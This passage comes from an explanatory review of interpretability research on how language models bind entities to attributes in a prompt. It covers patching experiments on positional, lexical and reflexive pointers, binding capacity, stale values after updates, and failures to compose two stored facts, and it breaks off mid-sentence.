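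They took the hidden state at the last token of the second prompt and patched it into the run on the original, at the last layer before the model retrieves its answer. In the second prompt, Ann is in group 2 and loves pie. The patched state should therefore contain the pointers "group 2", "Ann" and "pie", which lead to different items in the original:

- "Group 2" leads to jam, because Joe's group is second there.
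- "Ann" leads to ale, because Ann loves ale there.
- "Pie" leads to pie, which is Pete's item there.

If the model still answers "tea", the patch had no effect.

The answer "pie" is ambiguous because it is also the correct answer to the second prompt, so the patch might have carried over the answer itself instead of a pointer. To check, the researchers changed "pie" to "cod" in the second prompt. "Cod" appears nowhere in the original prompt, so a pointer to it would retrieve nothing there. Patching at the chosen layer did not make the model answer "cod". Patching one layer later did, which shows that the model can give an answer that is missing from the prompt. The state at the chosen layer therefore contained a pointer and not yet the word.

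### Near misses in the middle of a list

Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran the test on nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They used ten tasks, on subjects such as music festivals, laboratory experiments and transport. They ran two of the tasks on all nine models, and all ten tasks on two of the models.

With 20 groups, the answer followed the positional pointer when it indicated a group at the beginning or end of the list. For groups in the middle, the positional mechanism explained only about 20 percent of Gemma-2-2B's behaviour. Many of the other answers matched none of the three predictions but clustered around the group the pointer indicated, becoming rarer with distance. For example, a pointer to group 10 could retrieve the item from group 9 or 11.

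The hidden states suggest a reason. When the researchers trained probes to read a group's place in the list, the first and last groups were easy to tell apart from the rest, but the middle groups overlapped, and the overlap grew with the number of groups. The last group has a neighbour on only one side, which may help explain why the model does well at the end of the list, even though Zhou's finding that addresses crowd together late in a list seems to predict errors there.

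The other two mechanisms compensate in the middle, and which one helps more depends on the answer's position within its group. The model relies mostly on the reflexive mechanism when the answer comes first, as in "Who loves tea?", and on the lexical mechanism when it comes last. In groups of three entities with the answer in the middle, the model uses both.

### A formula for the answer scores

Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarised these findings in a formula for the score of each group $i$ in a list of $n$ groups:

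$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive pointers indicate. The first term is a Gaussian, or bell curve, centred on $i_P$, so it also gives some score to neighbouring groups. Its width depends on the place in the list:

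$$\sigma(i_P) = \alpha\left(\frac{i_P}{n}\right)^2 + \beta\,\frac{i_P}{n} + \gamma$$

Each of the other two terms adds a fixed amount to one group's score and nothing to the rest. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. The weights and the parameters $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ come from fitting the formula to the model's behaviour.

An example with invented weights shows how the model can pick the attribute from a neighbouring group. Suppose the question is "What does Joe love?" and the positional pointer wrongly indicates Pete's group, so $i_P = 3$, while the other two pointers correctly indicate Joe's group, group 2. Let $w_{\text{pos}} = 10$, $\sigma = 1$, $w_{\text{lex}} = 0.8$ and $w_{\text{ref}} = 0.2$.

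| Group | Positional term | Lexical and reflexive terms | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Ann, ale) | 0.54 | 0 | 0.54 | 2% |
| 2 (Joe, jam) | 2.42 | 1.00 | 3.42 | 31% |
| 3 (Pete, pie) | 3.99 | 0 | 3.99 | 55% |
| 4 (Tim, tea) | 2.42 | 0 | 2.42 | 12% |

The model answers "pie", although two of its three pointers indicate jam. If the lexical weight rises from 0.8 to 2.8, jam's score rises to 5.42 and its probability to 77 percent. With positive weights, a neighbour can never have the highest score when all three pointers indicate the right group. Under this formula, the model therefore misbinds only if at least one pointer is displaced or if it samples its answer and draws a lower-scoring one.

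To fit the formula, the researchers ran 150 patching experiments for each of the 8,000 combinations of $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ in lists of 20 groups. They averaged the resulting probabilities, fitted the weights on 70 percent of the combinations and held out the rest for validation and testing. They scored how closely the formula matched the averaged probabilities as one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which equals 1 for identical distributions. For Gemma-2-2B on the music task, the formula averaged 0.95. A strict positional rule, which puts all the probability on the indicated group, averaged 0.44, lower than the 0.50 from spreading the probability evenly over all groups.

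The gap between 0.95 and 0.44 reflects both what the lexical and reflexive mechanisms add and the strict rule's failure to allow near misses. A Gaussian positional term alone scored between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on where the answer stood in its group. Removing one term at a time shows the separate contributions more clearly. Without the reflexive term, the score fell from 0.95 to 0.69 when the answer came first in its group, but only from 0.94 to 0.92 when it came last. Without the lexical term, it fell only from 0.95 to 0.94 when the answer came first, but from 0.94 to 0.75 when it came last.

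The formula omits interactions between the pointers. The lexical term has a stronger effect when its group is close to the one the positional pointer indicates, and a weaker effect when its group is close to the one the reflexive pointer indicates. The formula also describes averages, so a wide Gaussian could mean that the positional pointer is blurred in every run, or that it is sharp but points to a different place each time.

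Gur-Arieh and colleagues also put up to 10,000 tokens of filler sentences, such as "this is a known fact", between the groups. The results on the boxes task changed little until the prompt was about ten times its original length. In longer prompts, the lexical mechanism weakened, while positional answers and near misses became slightly more common. At 10,000 tokens, the positional pointer carried almost no information about groups in the first half of the list, except the very first. The researchers suggest that this combination might explain the "lost in the middle" effect, in which models make poor use of information from the middle of a long prompt.

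### Splitting the attention score

Patching the last token shows which pointers it contains, but not how attention heads use them. Lee and colleagues used their comparison of matching and non-matching queries $q$ and keys $k$ to look inside the match itself:

$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[q k^\top \mid \text{match}] - \mathbb{E}[q k^\top \mid \text{no match}]$$

If everything else stays the same on average, the difference contains only the matching feature's contribution. The singular value decomposition of this difference matrix then gives the directions in which the match takes place. Lee and colleagues first checked the method on small attention heads they had trained on data with known features. It recovered the correct number of dimensions when the head had room for all the features, but not when it had to fit them into overlapping directions.

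They then gave Llama 3.1-8B prompts with nine objects in nine boxes and studied nine attention heads that attended to the correct box at least 30 percent of the time. They isolated the order match by comparing the box whose position in the list matched the queried object's position with the other boxes, and the lexical match by comparing prompts that differed in the queried object. In most heads, the order match needed two or three dimensions and the lexical match needed nine or ten.

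Next, they swapped these components between the key of the correct box and the key of another box. Swapping either the order or the lexical component moved some of the attention to the other box, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping random components of the same size had almost no effect.

Since the query is a sum of these components and a remainder, the attention score for each box $i$ splits in the same way:

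$$\ell_i = \ell_i^{\text{order}} + \ell_i^{\text{lexical}} + \ell_i^{\text{rest}}$$

Splitting a head's attention score into components can show which signal drew attention to a wrong box in a particular prompt. In one example, a head gave part of its order score to one wrong box and part of its lexical score to another. The final attention weights can hide such errors, because the softmax exaggerates the lead of the highest score. But part of the score remains unexplained, and researchers can find a component only if they know in advance which feature to look for.

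### How design and training change the mix

The balance between the mechanisms differs from model to model. Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, repeated the patching test on 22 open models, with 20 groups and all ten tasks. Thirteen of the models use rotary position embeddings in the same way in every layer. In all of these, the positional mechanism was the most common of the three. The other nine are hybrids, which treat position differently in different layers, and in all of them the lexical or the reflexive mechanism led. The extremes were far apart:

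| Share of outcomes | Positional | Lexical | Reflexive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B (standard) | 46% | 8% | 16% |
| Gemma-4 2B (hybrid) | 17% | 33% | 28% |

Across all 22 models, between 6 and 43 percent of outcomes matched neither the original answer nor any of the three predictions.

These models differ in many other ways, so Enouen and Galhotra also compared small models trained under the same conditions. Removing position information from the layers that attend to the whole text cut the ratio of positional to other retrieval from 0.30 to 0.14. The accuracy of a probe for an item's place in the list fell from 95 to 83 percent, while that of a probe for the object in each box stayed at 99 percent.

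Relying less on position made the hybrid more likely to confuse similar keys. In one test, a long text contained four numbers, each labelled with a key of four hyphenated words, and the model had to return the number for one key. When the keys had no words in common, the standard model scored 97 percent and the hybrid 88 percent. When they shared two words, the scores fell to 85 and 57 percent. In versions of the models trained on longer texts, 82 to 94 percent of the hybrid's errors gave another key's number. Most of the standard model's errors were of the same kind, but it made fewer of them. When the task was to return every number stored under a key, the hybrid scored 81 percent and the standard model 35 percent, because the hybrid then had no competing key to reject.

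Training data can also change the mix. In *Seeing to Generalize*, Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen models trained on images look up facts in plain text better than their text-only counterparts. To find out why, they trained a 12-layer transformer on a small lookup task. Each prompt lists coloured shapes, such as a red circle and a green triangle, then assigns an item to each shape. Given a colour such as red, the model must name the matching shape's item. It learned the task perfectly on training lists of up to eight shapes, but its accuracy averaged 37.2 percent on longer lists.

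Buzeta and colleagues then trained the same model on pictures of the shapes, and afterwards on a mixture of 20 percent pictures and 80 percent text, still with at most eight shapes. Its accuracy on longer text lists rose to 69.5 percent. Patching showed that the original model relied almost entirely on position in its final layer, while the retrained model mostly matched content, as in the lexical mechanism. They attribute the change to the pictures, in which a shape can appear anywhere, so its position doesn't help predict the answer. The model continued to use the new method when given text again.

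A picture also takes many more tokens than a short phrase, so the gain might have come from practice with longer sequences. To test this, the researchers inserted meaningless tokens into the text during training. This raised the text-only model to 57.5 percent, although it still relied mainly on position. Longer sequences alone can therefore produce 20 points of the 32-point gain. Training with both pictures and meaningless tokens gave 83.6 percent.

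In released Qwen models, each version trained on images had a higher ratio of content-based to positional retrieval than its text-only counterpart, but the difference was clear only in Qwen 3 (2.46 versus 1.82). Even the text-only versions had ratios above 1, meaning they relied more on content than on position. Enouen and Galhotra found the opposite in every Qwen model they tested. Both studies used the same patching method, so the result probably depends on the task.

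### Ordinary errors, natural text and frontier models

In the patching experiments, the researchers deliberately made the pointers indicate different groups. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues instead made the positional pointer indicate the same group as the lexical or the reflexive one, Gemma-2-2B consistently chose that group. Near misses around the indicated position therefore show how a model resolves a conflict between pointers. Such conflicts could plausibly explain ordinary misbinding too, but confirming this would take evidence that the pointers also conflict before wrong answers to unpatched prompts. None of these studies tested for this systematically.

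When a lookup fails, the model doesn't always pick a neighbour. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) blocked the pointer to the answer in models that answer questions about pictures with several panels. Of the wrong answers that followed, 40 percent named the leftmost panel, compared with 25 percent expected by chance.

The texts in these experiments are also simpler than most real ones. Gur-Arieh and colleagues got the same results with 12 different phrasings of the facts, and Prakash and colleagues extended their analysis to an existing set of stories, BigToM. But the filler sentences, by design, mention no people or objects that the model would need to track. An ordinary document refers to people by pronouns, mentions them repeatedly and scatters the facts about each one.

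All the models in these experiments have open weights, which patching requires. The largest is Llama-3.1-405B, which Prakash and colleagues tested only on stories with two characters. *Slot Machines* (2026) found that the models it examined keep information about the current and previous entities in separate parts of the same hidden state, but can make only limited use of the part about the previous entity. Newer frontier models succeeded at a task that exposes this limit, which suggests that they bind entities in more sophisticated ways and that the patching results may not apply to them.

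## Many bindings, long distances and facts that change

Most of the lookups described so far succeeded, but the prompts were short and their facts did not change. Models make more binding errors when a prompt contains many pairs, when a long stretch of text separates the facts from the question, or when a later sentence changes who has what.

### Counting the bindings a model can recall

In *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, Ravulapalli and Chadha gave models a list of $K$ pairs, each an entity and a one-word task, and asked for the task of one entity. An answer counted as correct if the right word scored highest among 25 possible task words, so random guessing gives 4 percent accuracy.

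They define capacity as the number of pairs at which recall falls halfway from the model's score on a single pair to chance:

$$r(K) = \frac{p(K) - b}{p(1) - b}, \qquad r(K_{50}) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Here $p(K)$ is recall with $K$ pairs and $b$ is chance. For a model that recalls a single pair 96 percent of the time, $K_{50}$ is the number of pairs at which recall falls to 50 percent. The measure for a wider set of models is coarser. It is the smallest number of pairs tested at which recall was below the halfway point, and it cannot exceed 24.

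Among 11 models with up to three billion parameters, $K_{50}$ grew as the number of parameters to the power 0.82, so doubling a model's size raised its capacity by about 77 percent. The exponent is uncertain, with an interval from 0.67 to 1.25.

In the wider set of 29 models, with up to 12 billion parameters, size predicted capacity poorly. The Pythia models had capacities of 3, 4, 6, 4 and 4 as they grew from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. The Qwen2.5 models rose from 3 to 10 to 24, then fell to 16. The median was 3 for models with older training recipes and 16 for those with modern ones, although both groups ranged from 3 to 24. The recipes differ in data, architecture and much else, so the comparison doesn't show which difference matters. In OLMo-2, the only family tested at each stage of training, capacity stayed at 16 through later training to follow instructions.

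Small transformers can still learn binding. One with only five million parameters, trained directly on the task, could learn between three and four pairs. Extrapolating the size law to a model this small would predict less than one pair, although the two figures measure different things. Among the training runs that succeeded, doubling the number of pairs took four to six times as many steps.

Ravulapalli and Chadha also tested whether models fail because the vectors for different entities overlap. They tried to predict individual errors and scored the predictions by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random error above a random correct answer, where 0.5 is guessing. An entity's position in the list alone gave an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.84 across seven models, and adding overlap raised it by at most 0.005. The importance of position is consistent with the blurred positional pointer that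 Gur-Arieh and colleagues found. But the wrong answers did not come from neighbouring pairs more often than chance, perhaps because these prompts had 256 tokens of filler before the question.

### Two bindings at one token

A model might save space by storing bindings for several entities at the same token. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey tested Qwen3-32B for this with 10,000 prompts, each describing eight characters in four sentences apiece. Each character's description implies one of 15 traits, such as patience or ambition. At the end of each sentence, they tested whether a probe could identify the trait of every character described so far.

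An ordinary probe assumes that the model always encodes "patient" in the same way. Their probe instead contains several classifiers, called slots, and a router that weights them for each character and position:

$$p_{e,t} = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_{e,t,k}\, W_k^\top h_t\Big)$$

Here $h_t$ is the hidden state at position $t$, $W_k$ is the classifier for slot $k$, and $\alpha_{e,t,k}$ is the weight the router gives slot $k$ for character $e$. Averaged over all characters and positions, the probe was right 30 percent of the time with one slot, 47 percent with two and 56 percent with four. Guessing would be right about 7 percent of the time.

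One slot mainly encoded the character being described, and another the character just before. The probe recovered the current character's trait almost perfectly and the previous one's well, but it was much less accurate for earlier characters, except the first in the list. The two slots used almost unrelated directions in the hidden state, so a token about Bob can encode both "Bob is cool" and "the previous character is tall" without mixing them up.

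Patching and similar interventions then showed what the model uses the second slot for. Suppose the prompt says that Alice is tall and then that Bob is cool. Changing the information about Alice at Bob's tokens affected the answer to "Who came after Alice?" and whether the model reported that two neighbouring characters had opposite traits. But it had virtually no effect when the question was whether anyone in the list was tall, or what the tall character was called. For those questions, the model relied on Alice's own tokens, even though a probe could read her trait at Bob's.

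This limit matters when one word needs two bindings, as in "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." To say what Bob prepares, a model must link "drinks" to both people and keep their roles distinct. A model that stored only one binding at each object and guessed the other would score 75 percent. Qwen3-32B scored barely above chance, and much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.3-70B, regularly made errors. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded most consistently.

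Most models were almost perfect when each fact had its own sentence. They also did much better with "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", where they can store each role at a different name. The difficulty therefore comes from the shared word, not the number of facts. How the stronger models avoid it is unknown, but they may keep two bindings at one token or move one to the next token.

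### Distance between fact and question

Filler can impair recall of even a single binding. In Ravulapalli and Chadha's tests, 256 tokens of unrelated text reduced recall of one pair by a median of 14 percentage points, and by 54 points in the worst case. With eight pairs, recall fell to between 10 and 31 percent in every model, including one that had scored 96 percent without filler.

Whether filler also reduces capacity depends on the baseline. $K_{50}$ fell by almost half when measured against each model's original score on a single pair, but hardly changed when measured against the model's lower single-pair score after filler. Filler may therefore make every binding harder to recall without reducing the number of bindings a model can keep apart.

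Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, examined what goes wrong at the moment of answering. In one task, the prompt sets KEY1 to "apple" and later KEY2 to "banana", with filler after each, and asks for KEY1. In a harder one, the prompt gives the same key three values and asks for the first. The answer must come from a set of about 50 candidate words. They distinguish two stages at which the model can fail, using its scores $z$ for possible next tokens:

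$$\text{gate gap} = \max_{v \in C} z(v) - \max_{x \notin C} z(x)$$

$$\text{value gap} = z(v^*) - \max_{v \in C,\, v \neq v^*} z(v)$$

$C$ is the set of candidates and $v^*$ is the correct one. If the gate gap is negative, the model outputs something that is not a candidate, such as a punctuation mark, which is a gating error. If the gate gap is positive but the value gap is negative, the model outputs a wrong candidate, which the paper calls a binding error. This category is slightly broader than misbinding because the wrong word doesn't have to appear in the prompt.

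On the first task, Qwen2.5-3B was right 99.9 percent of the time with 128 tokens of filler, 11 percent with 256 and never with 1,024. At 512 tokens, 98 percent of its errors were wrong candidates. The filler repeated the competing word twelve times, which encourages that kind of error. When the filler repeated a single irrelevant token instead, accuracy at 512 tokens was also zero, but 99 percent of the errors were gating errors. The type of error therefore depends on the filler's content as well as its length.

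To describe a model that has the answer but doesn't give it, Karim and colleagues distinguish available from used information:

$$I_{\text{avail}} = I(V; H), \qquad I_{\text{used}} = I(V; Y), \qquad \eta = \frac{I_{\text{used}}}{I_{\text{avail}}}$$

$V$ is the correct value, $H$ the final hidden state and $Y$ the model's choice among the candidates. Mutual information, $I$, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Because the model computes its choice from the hidden state, the choice can't contain more information about $V$ than the state does, so $\eta$ lies between 0 and 1. A low value means the answer is present in the state but has little influence on the output. At 256 tokens, a probe recovered the correct value in 74 percent of wrong-candidate errors, against 2 percent by chance. Longer filler also reduced what the probe could recover, to 39 percent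 at 512 tokens.

Karim and colleagues then patched parts of a run that gave the right answer into one that gave a wrong answer. The two runs had the same facts but different filler. Copying the output of certain late attention layers restored part of the correct word's lead. Copying the output of the last feed-forward layer in Qwen and Gemma models made the result worse, and the researchers conclude that late feed-forward layers corrupt bindings. That doesn't quite follow, because the harmful output came from the run that gave the right answer.

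Restating the correct binding every 128 tokens had a much larger effect. With 1,024 tokens of filler, it raised Qwen2.5-3B from 0 to 399 correct answers out of 400. The restatements kept a copy of the fact within about 128 tokens of the question, a distance at which the model already had almost no trouble. On the same task with 2,048 tokens of filler, Llama-3.2-3B improved from 0 to 85 percent correct.

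On the harder task at that length, restating the binding gave Llama one correct answer in 400. Karim and colleagues attribute this to gating, although the correct word also scored below the highest-scoring alternative on average. They planned two controls, restating something irrelevant and restating a wrong value, but report no results for either. Some of the benefit of restating might therefore come from repeating the format rather than the fact.

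### Swapping the contents of two boxes

A model also has to handle facts that change. For example, it might read "Box R contains the rabbit. Box S contains the sock. Swap the items of Box S and Box R" and then be asked what Box R contains. It could work out the new contents of both boxes as soon as it reads the swap, or it could keep the original bindings and apply the swap only when it reaches the question.

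Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, found evidence for the later correction in four Gemma and Llama models. If Box R and the rabbit have tag 0, and Box S and the sock have tag 1, the swap acts as a rule for exchanging tags:

$$\rho(0) = 1, \qquad \rho(1) = 0, \qquad \rho(k) = k \text{ for any other box}$$

The model then answers in these steps:

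1. It binds each box to its original item, as it would without a swap.
2. At the swap sentence, attention heads carry forward information about where Box S stands in the list.
3. When the question names Box R, other heads use the swap to replace tag 0 with tag 1.
4. At the last token, a group of heads uses tag 1 to direct attention to the sock.
5. A final group copies "sock" from the place where the prompt first mentions it.

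The researchers located these steps by patching, mostly in prompts with three boxes. Information about the sock travelled directly from its first mention to the answer, while information about the boxes passed through the swap sentence. The researchers then copied hidden states from a prompt with a different swap. Copying the state at the full stop after the swap had only a limited effect, on the box in question. Copying the state at the last token changed the answers more strongly, and for all three boxes. This suggests that the model had not already updated every box at the full stop, since the state there should then have carried all the new contents.

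In Gemma 2 9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough for 89 percent accuracy. The full model scored 100 percent, and random sets of 38 heads scored 34 percent, about chance for three items.

Gemma and Llama differ in how they match tags. Oh and Demberg changed the tag in the query at the last token, in the keys at the boxes and items, or in both. If attention depends on a match between query and key, changing either should redirect attention to the other pair, and the two changes together should cancel out. The table gives the change in the log ratio of attention to the other pair to attention to the original pair.

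| Tag changed in | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 2.66 | 0.26 | −0.46 | 0.18 |
| Keys | 2.08 | 0.29 | 1.32 | 1.20 |
| Both | −0.12 | −0.04 | 1.69 | 0.98 |
| Random direction | −0.28 | −0.12 | −0.10 | 0.17 |

Both Gemma models show the expected cancellation, but the effects are small in the larger one. In the Llama models, only the keys matter much, and changing the query as well does not undo the effect. Llama's queries may encode the tag in a form that adding an average difference vector cannot change, a limitation Oh and Demberg acknowledge. The main experiments also involve only one swap, which is much simpler than keeping a running record of events.

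### Removed objects and outdated values

With longer sequences of changes, models still seem to wait until they are asked about a box to work out what it contains. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, gave CodeLlama-13B descriptions of seven boxes followed by instructions to add, remove or move objects. At the last token before the answer, probes predicted whether an object was in the queried box with almost 90 percent accuracy, but probes for which box held each object stayed below 30 percent.

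The model adds an object much as it binds one in the original description. It removes an object by marking the object's token for suppression, regardless of the box. This works only if each object is in a single box and does not return after being removed. Tang and colleagues therefore predicted that a model told to remove the hat from Box 0, when the hat is in Box 3, would wrongly treat Box 3 as no longer containing it. CodeLlama-13B made this error in 84 percent of cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 49 percent. Erasing the mark from the hidden state brought the hat back in about 60 percent of these failures or slightly more.

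Repeated updates to one fact cause a different error, in which the model returns an outdated value. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, gave models streams of updates to 46 variables and asked for the latest value of each. Accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of updates, even at a constant prompt length. It fell less in larger models, but a longer context window did not help.

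Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, call this error stale binding. The old value did belong to the right variable, so the error isn't misbinding. Of 333 errors by Qwen2.5-7B, 331 were old values of the queried variable. The model was nearly perfect on equally long prompts without updates.

A simplified attention layer shows how this could happen with every value still in the prompt. Suppose the current value's attention score exceeds that of each of $k$ old values by $\Delta$, and the model copies each value with a probability equal to its attention weight. Then

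$$P(\text{current}) = \frac{1}{1 + k e^{-\Delta}}$$

With $\Delta = 2$, the probability is 88 percent with one old value, 48 percent with eight and 10 percent with 64. The current value always has the highest score, but eight or more old values together outweigh it.

More recent models handle simple updates well but can fail on complex ones. Guo and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 on warehouse and software logs with 2,048 operations. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Opus 4.8 answered 18, but both answered all 40 correctly when the prompt gave the final state. Nine of Opus's failures came from reaching the output limit. The model has to compute the current state through a long chain of events, so the errors may come from that computation rather than from the lookup.

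### Missing, blurred or not retrieved

A wrong answer may mean that the model never formed the binding, that it formed one which later text overwrote or blurred, or that the binding is intact and the lookup missed it. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these faults, as Ravulapalli and Chadha show with a simple formula. Suppose a model retains a binding with probability $s$, finds a retained binding with probability $a$, and otherwise guesses:

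$$p = b + (1 - b)\,s\,a$$

Recall alone doesn't distinguish a model that has lost half its bindings and finds the rest from one that retains them all but finds only half. Restating the fact doesn't distinguish the faults either, because a new copy can help with any of them.

Later text can't overwrite a binding, because later tokens never change earlier hidden states. *Lost with a Map* (2026) tested 304 updates in dialogues and could still read the old value at its original mention with 87 to 90 percent accuracy, and the new value at its own mention with 89 to 94 percent accuracy. The model can still confuse bindings if their tags are too close, or if later text adds competitors that match the query almost as well.

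Patching can tell the faults apart if researchers replace the stored fact and the query separately. They need a prompt that the model gets wrong and a matched one that it gets right, from which to copy the replacements. In the clearest cases, one would expect these results:

| Fault | Question asked at once, with no competing facts | Replace the states at the fact | Replace only the query |
|---|---|---|---|
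| Never formed | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Formed but blurred | Right | Right | Unreliable |
| Intact but not retrieved | Right | Wrong | Right |

Manually directing attention to the correct word is a weaker test of binding. Guo and colleagues corrected 395 of 467 old-value errors in Llama-3.1-8B this way, but a separate program had already identified the correct word. The result shows that the model could copy the word, but not that it had bound the word to the variable.

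Their patching experiments are more informative. For 120 prompts that Qwen2.5-7B got wrong, they made matching prompts that assigned the old values to other variables, so that the old values no longer competed with the current one. Copying the old values' keys from the matching prompts into the failing ones closed 49 percent of the gap in scores between failure and success. Copying the current value's key made the error worse. The error therefore came mainly from the competing old values, not from the current value's key.

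The result was different in the smaller Pythia-160M, and it depended on when the question came. When the question immediately followed the update, replacing the key at the update corrected 93 percent of failures, so the stored key had been faulty. When the rest of the conversation came first, including another mention of the old value, the same repair corrected only 9 percent. Later tokens could not have damaged the repaired key, so in most of these cases the lookup must have missed a binding that could have been retrieved right after the update.

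## The two-hop curse: knowing both facts and failing to combine them

Composition errors can occur even when nothing in the prompt competes with the right answer, because the facts involved are usually stored in the weights. Ofir Press and colleagues introduced a measure of these errors in 2022, the compositionality gap. It considers only the two-hop questions for which the model answers both single-hop questions correctly, and gives the share of those that the model gets wrong:

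$$\text{gap} = P(\text{two-hop answer wrong} \mid \text{both single-hop answers right})$$

Suppose a model can name the performers of 100 songs and, when asked separately, each performer's spouse. If it gives the right answer for only 60 of the songs when a single question asks for the spouse of the song's performer, the gap is 40 percent. Press and colleagues found a gap of about that size in GPT-3. Larger versions answered more of the single-fact questions correctly, but the gap did not shrink.

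One correct answer is weak evidence that a model knows a fact, because the model may fail when the question is rephrased. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Composition Collapse*, therefore count a fact as known only if the model gets it right across several paraphrases. This stricter rule removed 15 to 44 percent of the cases that would normally count, but it lowered the measured failure rate by only 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points, so unstable knowledge of the individual facts accounts for a small part of the failure to combine them.

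Yu and colleagues also compared models that knew their facts about equally well. On questions about which of two events came first, Qwen3-8B never failed, Qwen2.5-7B failed 12 percent of the time and DeepHermes-3 failed 47 percent of the time. The samples are tiny, at 17 to 25 questions per model. These questions are easier in one respect than the one about *Imagine*, because the model can look up the two dates independently. In a two-hop question, the second lookup can't start until the first has produced the bridge entity.

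### Memorised pairs and lucky guesses

The compositionality gap can make a model look better at combining facts than it is. For example, answering which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born takes two hops, from Johansson to 1984 and from 1984 to the United States. But a model could also answer "the United States" without using 1984, because training text often mentions Johansson and the United States together or because the United States is a common answer to questions about countries.

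A simple formula shows how much this can matter. Suppose a model really combines the facts in a share $c$ of the questions. Among the rest, it has memorised the right pairing for a share $m$, and otherwise it guesses, with success rate $g$:

$$\text{accuracy} = c + (1 - c)\,[\,m + (1 - m)\,g\,]$$

With $c = 0$, $m = 0.3$ and $g = 0.2$, accuracy is 44 percent. The measured gap is therefore 56 percent instead of 100, even though the model never combines the two facts.

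Biran and colleagues' truncated prompts remove many such cases, but they can miss cases where a model has memorised the answer to the whole two-hop question. In 2024, Sohee Yang and colleagues went further with a test set called SOCRATES. They dropped questions whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in training text, using large public document collections as a stand-in for training data that companies don't disclose. They also chose relations that make the answer hard to guess, and removed questions that a model could answer from part of the wording.

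After filtering, accuracy depended heavily on the type of bridge entity. When it was a country, the best models correctly answered about 80 percent of the questions for which they knew both facts. When it was a year, as in the Johansson question, they correctly answered about 5 percent. So the models still showed some latent composition, but the gap ranged from about 20 percent for countries to about 95 percent for years.

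Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, doubt that any filter of this kind can settle the question, because searching all of a model's training data is difficult. A pair that never appears together in the public datasets may still appear together in a company's own data.

### Three experiments with invented facts

Balesni and colleagues avoided the problem by inventing the facts. They generated 693 triplets, each containing two people and a city. In one, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. No text outside the experiment connects Russ with Showing, so a model that consistently names the birthplace of Russ's spouse must have combined the two facts.

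For 450 of the triplets, the training data included both facts and the two-hop question, answered once with the intermediate step written out and once without it. These examples taught the models the task. For the other 243, the data included only the individual facts, in separate documents, and the researchers kept the two-hop questions for testing. They wrote each item in 30 phrasings so that the models would learn the facts and not just particular sentences. They then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on the resulting 68,580 question-and-answer pairs.

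All four models learned the individual facts and could combine them when they wrote out the intermediate step, but they scored at chance when they had to answer immediately.

A model can answer incorrectly and still assign the right answer a raised probability, so the researchers also measured the loss, which is lower when the correct answer is assigned more probability. For Llama and Qwen, the loss on the correct cities was nearly the same throughout training as the loss on cities shuffled at random among the questions. After training on the facts about Russ and Hay, the models assigned Showing no more probability than any other city. The researchers also tried to induce composition by controlling which layers stored each fact and by training the model to represent the bridge entity internally, but neither method worked.

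In the paper's Experiment 3, Llama 3 8B could answer some two-hop questions without chain of thought when the two facts appeared together, either in the same training document or in the prompt. When they shared a document, remarks about the couple's height and hobbies between the two facts did little harm, but facts about three other couples reduced accuracy, and facts about ten couples reduced it to chance. Even then, the loss on the correct answers stayed below the loss on shuffled answers.

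The success with shared documents may reflect memorisation rather than composition. Balesni and colleagues acknowledge that a model that reads about Russ, Hay and Showing in one document can learn to predict Showing directly from Russ, which is the kind of memorised pair the experiment was meant to exclude. The success with facts in the prompt is better evidence of composition, since the model had never seen those facts before.

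Models can also fail to combine facts that are in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports tests of models trained from scratch, with up to eight billion parameters and a trillion tokens of text. The prompt gives three people's birth years, lists three pairs of people, each pair born in the same year, and asks for a birth year that follows from combining these facts. Guessing gives 33.3 percent accuracy, and no model reliably did better. The largest models had begun to develop the ability, but adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage over guessing. Yu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B invented facts about families, places and quantities in the prompt. The model answered every sub-question correctly in 36 cases, but got the full question wrong in 89 percent of them.

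Mixing invented and natural facts gave a different result (Experiment 4). For example, Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B that the favourite programming language of a fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen is Scala, and relied on its original training for the fact that Martin Odersky created Scala. They then asked who created Nadia's favourite programming language. Since Nadia doesn't exist, the original training data cannot have included the fact that Odersky created her favourite language. The experiment used 17 sets of invented facts, with about 20 facts in each, and 63 kinds of two-hop question.

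The model answered more than 99 percent of the first-hop questions correctly, about 65 percent of the second-hop questions, and about 20 percent of the two-hop questions without chain of thought. The loss on the correct answers was well below the loss on shuffled answers, which is evidence against lucky guessing.

Twenty percent is more impressive than it sounds, because the model often lacked the second fact. If success on one hop is independent of success on the other, the two accuracies imply a rough ceiling:

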